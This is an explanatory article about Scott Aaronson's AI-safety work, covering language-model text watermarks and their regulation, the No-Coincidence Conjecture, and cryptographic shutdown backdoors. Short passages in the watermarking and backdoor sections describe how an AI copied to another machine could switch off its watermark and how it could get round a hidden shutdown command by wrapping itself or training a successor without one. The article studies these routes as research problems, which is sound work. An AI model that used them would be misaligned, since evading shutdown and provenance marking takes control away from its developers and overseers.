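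Later research improved resistance to edits more than resistance to paraphrase. An earlier scheme preserved the model's probabilities and survived insertions and deletions, but it limited the variety of the output and was slow to check. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) built on it to make a faster scheme with far more variety, which they tested on two open models. They also gave a proof of undetectability, but for a separate, theoretical scheme.

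To survive translation, a watermark would have to lie in a text's meaning instead of its words. SemStamp, a 2023 method, partly does this by rejecting candidate sentences until the meaning of one falls in a region that the key allows. A paraphrase with nearly the same meaning will often stay in that region. In October 2025 Aaronson still described watermarking at the level of meaning as an open question, and said he did not know how to define the goal precisely.

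### Why OpenAI held back and Google did not

In 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include his watermark in future releases of GPT, but the company never used it. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2024, reported that the watermark and a detector had been ready for about a year while the company argued over whether to release them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI also said that month that it worried about stigmatising people who use ChatGPT to write in a language that isn't their own. Aaronson similarly says the company feared customers would leave for a competitor. If only one company watermarks its text, it risks losing customers, and cheats can still use another model.

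Google went ahead with SynthID-Text, which Aaronson calls "extremely similar" to his proposal. Its DeepMind researchers described the system in Nature in October 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The server draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, a pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding tokens gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value advances, and a coin toss settles ties. To anyone without the key, all the candidates have the same chance of winning, so the winner is a random draw from the model's probabilities. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually many 1s.

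Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text's tournament both produce text that looks biased only to someone with the key. In Aaronson's method, the key, the preceding tokens and the probabilities completely determine the next token, while the tournament keeps some true randomness. SynthID-Text also leaves a token unmarked if the words before it have already occurred, which avoids some of the repetition that could reveal a watermark.

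Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates, which differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't mind the effect on quality, but the test measured only reactions to the text, so it doesn't address OpenAI's worry about how customers would react to the possibility of getting caught.

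### The law on AI-generated text

European law removed much of the commercial reason to delay watermarking. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to make its output, including text, detectable by machine as AI-generated. Models already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The Act also requires those who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to label them clearly.

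The European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. According to the legal site Mondaq, a draft of the code would have let companies rely on logs of their output where watermarks were unreliable, as they can be for text. Such logs are similar to the database that Aaronson had rejected because of privacy concerns.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires less, covering images, video and audio but not text. In 2025 Aaronson told a reader that the state had passed AB 3211, which also exempted text from its watermarking requirement, but that bill did not become law.

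That August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new models. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to Europe. The company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the whole family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. This is the clearest acknowledgement of his influence from a company that uses such a watermark.

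OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Its watermark, textGrain, was to reach ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some of those models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that textGrain "matched or exceeded" methods such as SynthID. Southern (2026) notes in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that editing could weaken the signal in the company's own tests. OpenAI describes a statistical signal in the choice of words. This description would fit Aaronson's scheme but also its rivals, so it does not show that the company has revived his design.

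### Who can check a text

Most teachers still can't use these watermarks. Google makes people apply for its text detector, and Aaronson complained in 2025 that Google had been "stingy" with access. OpenAI considers applications case by case and approves only organisations, including universities. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but Stellman (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people could not test for Claude's watermark.

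Access to watermark detectors is restricted because anyone with unlimited use of one could keep altering a text until the signal disappeared. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a company is watermarking at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) looked for a watermark in Claude without the key, by asking it to choose between words such as "plums" and "limes" after different strings of digits. A published test found nothing in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a strong effect in a model that Anthropic said was watermarked and none in two that were then listed as unmarked. But Claude had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the digit strings, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unwatermarked model from another company also showed an effect of the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic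 listed the other two models as watermarked and one of them began to show the same pattern without any refusals.

Even a working detector cannot determine everything a teacher would want to know. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every English word. The watermark disappears if Claude writes the essay and another program translates it.

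### Cheating and superintelligence

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and not so much about stopping undergraduates from using ChatGPT. When Filan asked him in 2023 how the two were connected, Aaronson compared the situation to P versus NP, where researchers have solved many problems that they would have to solve on the way to any answer, but don't know how much work remains.

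In 2025 Aaronson replied more specifically that watermarking raises the general question of whether people can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own. An answer would be useful well beyond universities, for instance in tracing messages from an AI acting against its developers' wishes.

The watermarks that companies use today work outside the neural network, when the server chooses each token, so whoever controls the server can switch them off. An AI that had copied itself to another machine could also switch them off. A watermark that survived such copying would have to be part of the model itself, as in Christ and Gunn's work on open models, and the AI would have to be unable to remove it or to pass its text through another model.

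## Bringing theorists to alignment problems, 2023 to 2026

Aaronson made progress on watermarking after he turned a practical worry into a mathematical problem, and in Austin he has been looking for more worries that theorists can treat the same way. In 2025 he announced what he called a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, to support a research group at the University of Texas for three years. He already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on alignment, and that autumn he advertised for more students and for two-year postdocs starting in 2026.

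He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where any alignment researcher could bring a question in theoretical computer science. He advertised ten-week visits to Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) in both announcements. He and some of his students work closely with ARC's staff.

The group has research problems but no overall programme. In his October 2025 talk at a workshop of the UK's AI Security Institute, Aaronson admitted that after a few years he still had no systematic account of what theorists could do for alignment. Instead he had "a collection of vignettes", problems where theory had helped or plausibly could.

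Aaronson answered the objection that theory trails practice by listing areas where theory might still contribute, such as interpretability, backdoors and debate. One reader also worried that theorists were competing with successful engineers and shaping their research to look important. Aaronson replied that if theory had nothing to offer, he could contribute to the field mainly through moral philosophy and political advocacy.

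### The No-Coincidence Conjecture

Aaronson thinks theorists may have the most to contribute to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal computations. The theoretical question is what someone can learn from the weights in polynomial time that they couldn't learn by running the network. Cryptography can probably hide some facts about a network, and deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. Christiano, then at ARC, raised a question that these limits don't settle.

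Suppose a network with random weights takes 20 bits as input and gives 10 numbers as output, and an output of ten negative numbers stands for catastrophe. Each number is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given input leads to catastrophe with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, a little over a million, so about 1,024 of them should be catastrophic. If the outputs for different inputs were fully independent, the chance of having no catastrophic input would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so anyone who found such a network would want an explanation.

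Christiano conjectured that whenever a network has no catastrophic input, there is a short explanation of why. In the general version, the network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and a polynomial-time verifier takes the network and a proposed explanation as input. The verifier must accept some explanation for every network with no catastrophic input, and it must reject every explanation for at least 99% of random networks.

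Suppose, for example, that the last layer computes output 7 as the negative of output 3. The two can't both be negative, so the outputs can never all be negative. The verifier can confirm this by comparing two rows of weights, without running the network. Random networks almost never have such a pair of rows, so the verifier would hardly ever accept this explanation for a random network.

People who test AI models face a similar problem. They can't try every prompt, so they may never find the rare one that leads to disaster. If the conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, which would make interpretability more promising. But it would show only that an explanation exists, and finding one might take exponentially long, as solving a sudoku can. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable networks may be common, and researchers should expect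 to find inscrutable parts inside AI models.

Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network with this property usually has it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Luck is unlikely to explain the property when n is large. For n = 30, independent outputs would avoid catastrophe with a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 466 million, while a million bits can describe only about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ networks. Luck alone would almost certainly produce no such network of that size, so if one exists, its weights must contain some other reason for the property. But that reason might have no description short enough for a verifier to check.

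### Which networks make the question meaningful

ARC first posed the problem for random reversible circuits, arrangements of logic gates that can also run backwards. Mathematicians had already proved that such a circuit's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Aaronson was happy to think about these circuits but worried that they might differ from neural networks in important ways. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at his university, worked out which random neural networks behave like these circuits.

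The answer depends on the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its outputs therefore have a positive average for any input, and this shared positive average makes the representations of different inputs more similar at every layer. Two inputs that start uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added.

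A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. In the example with ten outputs, about 1,023 out of 1,024 such networks would have no catastrophic input, so finding none would not be a coincidence that needs explaining.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show that a wide network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over the standard normal distribution. They scale the weights so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, and require that no input is a multiple of another.

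In the proof, Dunbar and Aaronson track the correlation k between two inputs through the network. At the next layer the correlation is c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …, where the coefficients are never negative and add to 1. Apart from a simple case that they treat separately, repeating this step brings any starting value between −1 and 1 towards a single fixed point. That point is zero exactly when c₀ is zero, and c₀ is the square of the function's average divided by the average of its square.

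The average of ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π) meets the condition. Aaronson's blog gives the shift as 1/√π, which is too large. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetrical about zero, needs no adjustment. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually shrinks by about a quarter per layer.

Independence between pairs of inputs is enough to make networks with no catastrophic inputs rare. The number of catastrophic inputs still averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 32. The chance of having none is therefore below one in a thousand, by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average. That is well below the 1% of random networks on which the verifier is allowed to make mistakes.

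The theorem relies on an approximation physicists developed for wide networks, which ignores some small effects. For most activation functions, the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. The theorem also covers only random weights, whereas real models get their behaviour from training. Dunbar and Aaronson have found neural networks for which Christiano's question makes sense, but they have not answered it.

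### Training digests, hidden commands and unfamiliar inputs

Training data might help explain a model better than its weights alone, but there is far too much data to study. Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist at ARC, asked whether a short digest could always replace it. Let x be the training data and all the random choices made during training, n² bits in total, and let f(x) be the finished model, of n bits. The digest can be at most a constant multiple of n bits long. It must be easy to compute from x, and any property of the model that is easy to compute given x must also be easy to compute given the digest.

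Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let the "model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed number b. Anyone who knows x can work out the same remainder for cˣ, where c is another number. The remainder when x is divided by (p−1)(q−1) is a short digest for this. For example, if p = 3, q = 5 and x = 1,003, the divisor is 8 and the digest is 3. Both 7¹⁰⁰³ and 7³ leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 15.

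But calculating this digest seems to require p and q, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find those efficiently when N is large. Nobody has ruled out a different digest that is easier to compute. A quantum computer could factor N, so the example would not work against one.

Cryptographers may also be able to hide commands in a model. Aaronson imagines developers training an AI to shut down on the command ROSEBUD456, and hiding the command so well that the AI could not find it in its own weights in any reasonable time. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that such undetectable backdoors are possible in some kinds of machine learning model. They assumed that certain problems are hard, including finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical problems with the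 paper, and Aaronson thinks the matter needs more work.

An AI could get around a backdoor even if it couldn't detect it. It could wrap itself in a program that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a second AI with the same goals and no backdoor. Aaronson therefore wants to define a kind of backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up abilities it would otherwise keep. Undetectable backdoors are also in tension with interpretability, because they must stay hidden even when the weights are inspected closely. The two are compatible in principle, since the No-Coincidence Conjecture is only that explanations exist, and cryptography can hide them.

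Another of his problems is how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. Theorists have been able to explain since the 1980s why learning works on familiar ones. If a learner chooses among a million rules and finds one that fits 370 random examples, then with 99% confidence that rule will be wrong on at most 5% of new examples. This guarantee holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

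Aaronson argues that alignment has to hold in situations a model's testers never tried, since a released model will meet them. Besides sparsity, he suggests looking at the maximum margin principle, which means choosing the rule that separates two kinds of example by the widest gap. So far this is only a direction for research.

### Theory that came from elsewhere

Christiano and Neyman supplied two of the best-defined problems on Aaronson's list, and ARC has a much larger programme of its own. The critique *ARC's research agenda* describes it in five parts. The first is to estimate a model's properties from its weights and an explanation of its structure, without running it, at least as efficiently as sampling. A sample of 10,000 inputs measures the frequency of a common behaviour to within about one percentage point, but it will usually miss one that occurs once in a million inputs. A later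 part requires a mathematically precise function that scores a model's outputs, which is close to the definition of goodness that Sutskever used to ask Aaronson for.

Debate theory has also advanced mainly without Aaronson. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate gave protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial-time computation to win, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both that paper and the original debate proposal, has since cofounded the research organisation Resolution. Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. According to Reed's summary, Irving said that AI companies' alignment plans might work but lacked compelling evidence for the step from human-level to superhuman systems.

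Public money is also available through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It invites proposals in several fields, including complexity theory. The main research programmes would exist without Aaronson, but he has given students a place to do this work, contributed a theorem about one of ARC's questions, and publicised the work to theorists who read his blog.

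### The appeal of September 2026

By September 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve a series of problems that Aaronson had cared about for years, including one in quantum complexity that he had helped to popularise in 2007. In his post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He urged mathematical researchers who wanted to confront "the tsunami head-on" to join the dozens of colleagues who had moved into alignment. He recommended an essay by his friend Mike Winer, a physicist who had left the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for ARC, and another by Xiaoyu He.

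In *AI chased me from academia* (2026), Winer writes that a Twitter thread about Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, convinced him in 2023 that AI would overtake people. He became so anxious that he saw a therapist, who had him limit his worrying to one hour a day. Then he called a friend at ARC and spent a week there, but could not explain what his project had to do with safety. For the next two years he tried to combine physics with research on neural networks, but he now thinks the resulting papers were no use for alignment.

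On a longer visit in 2025, Winer listed everything ARC would have to achieve, guessed the probability of each step and multiplied them together to get 8.5%. He took this as a good reason to give up until another visitor pointed out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone on Earth was a very big deal. That December he told Juan Maldacena, the physicist who had hired him, that he was leaving. Winer doesn't mention Aaronson in this account.

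ARC has recruited through its own personal contacts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit by a writer who had known of ARC since its founding and went because Winer invited him.

Jacob Tsimerman, the best-known mathematician to change course, did so before Aaronson's appeal. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that summer, he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made the change because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In early September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bypass academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman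 admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than better theory.

The day after Aaronson's post, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to warn its president about the speed of AI development (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). Mathematicians had seen the evidence in their own work, and Aaronson was one of several prominent people telling them what to do about it.

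Some doubted that alignment had suitable work for theorists. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician complained that some of the best people in mathematics were going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction for five minutes. The post was mainly meant to stop that, and recruiting them to alignment was "a stretch goal". One reader replied that many alignment problems were either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed. Another had just released more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated. If the readers' complaint is right, alignment needs well-posed questions more than recruits, and Aaronson's consulting shop at least tries to provide such questions.

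### What is left for human theorists

More proofs followed the appeal when OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The release also answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

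A month later, AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) was satisfied to have been right but disappointed that people had not proved it first. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Yupan Liu, with some help from AI, also proved that quantum interactive proofs need only two messages to reach their full power. Aaronson remarked that Liu's proof would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but that he now had to remind himself it had happened.

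Several of these proofs came with certificates that a simple program can check. This is a version of what OpenAI's alignment team had hoped for in 2022, but it works here because the theorems, unlike the goal of alignment, are stated exactly.

A certificate also doesn't help anyone understand a proof. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. Aaronson bases his case for human theorists on understanding. He wants human insight to stay central to mathematics for as long as possible, partly because he worries about misaligned AI, but he accepts that it may not stay central. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen as if they were spectators.

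None of the AI results Aaronson singled out that autumn settles the No-Coincidence Conjecture or Neyman's digest question. Both are stated precisely, so they are the kind of problem AI has been solving. But someone still has to work out what theorem to prove about unremovable backdoors and about watermarks on ideas.
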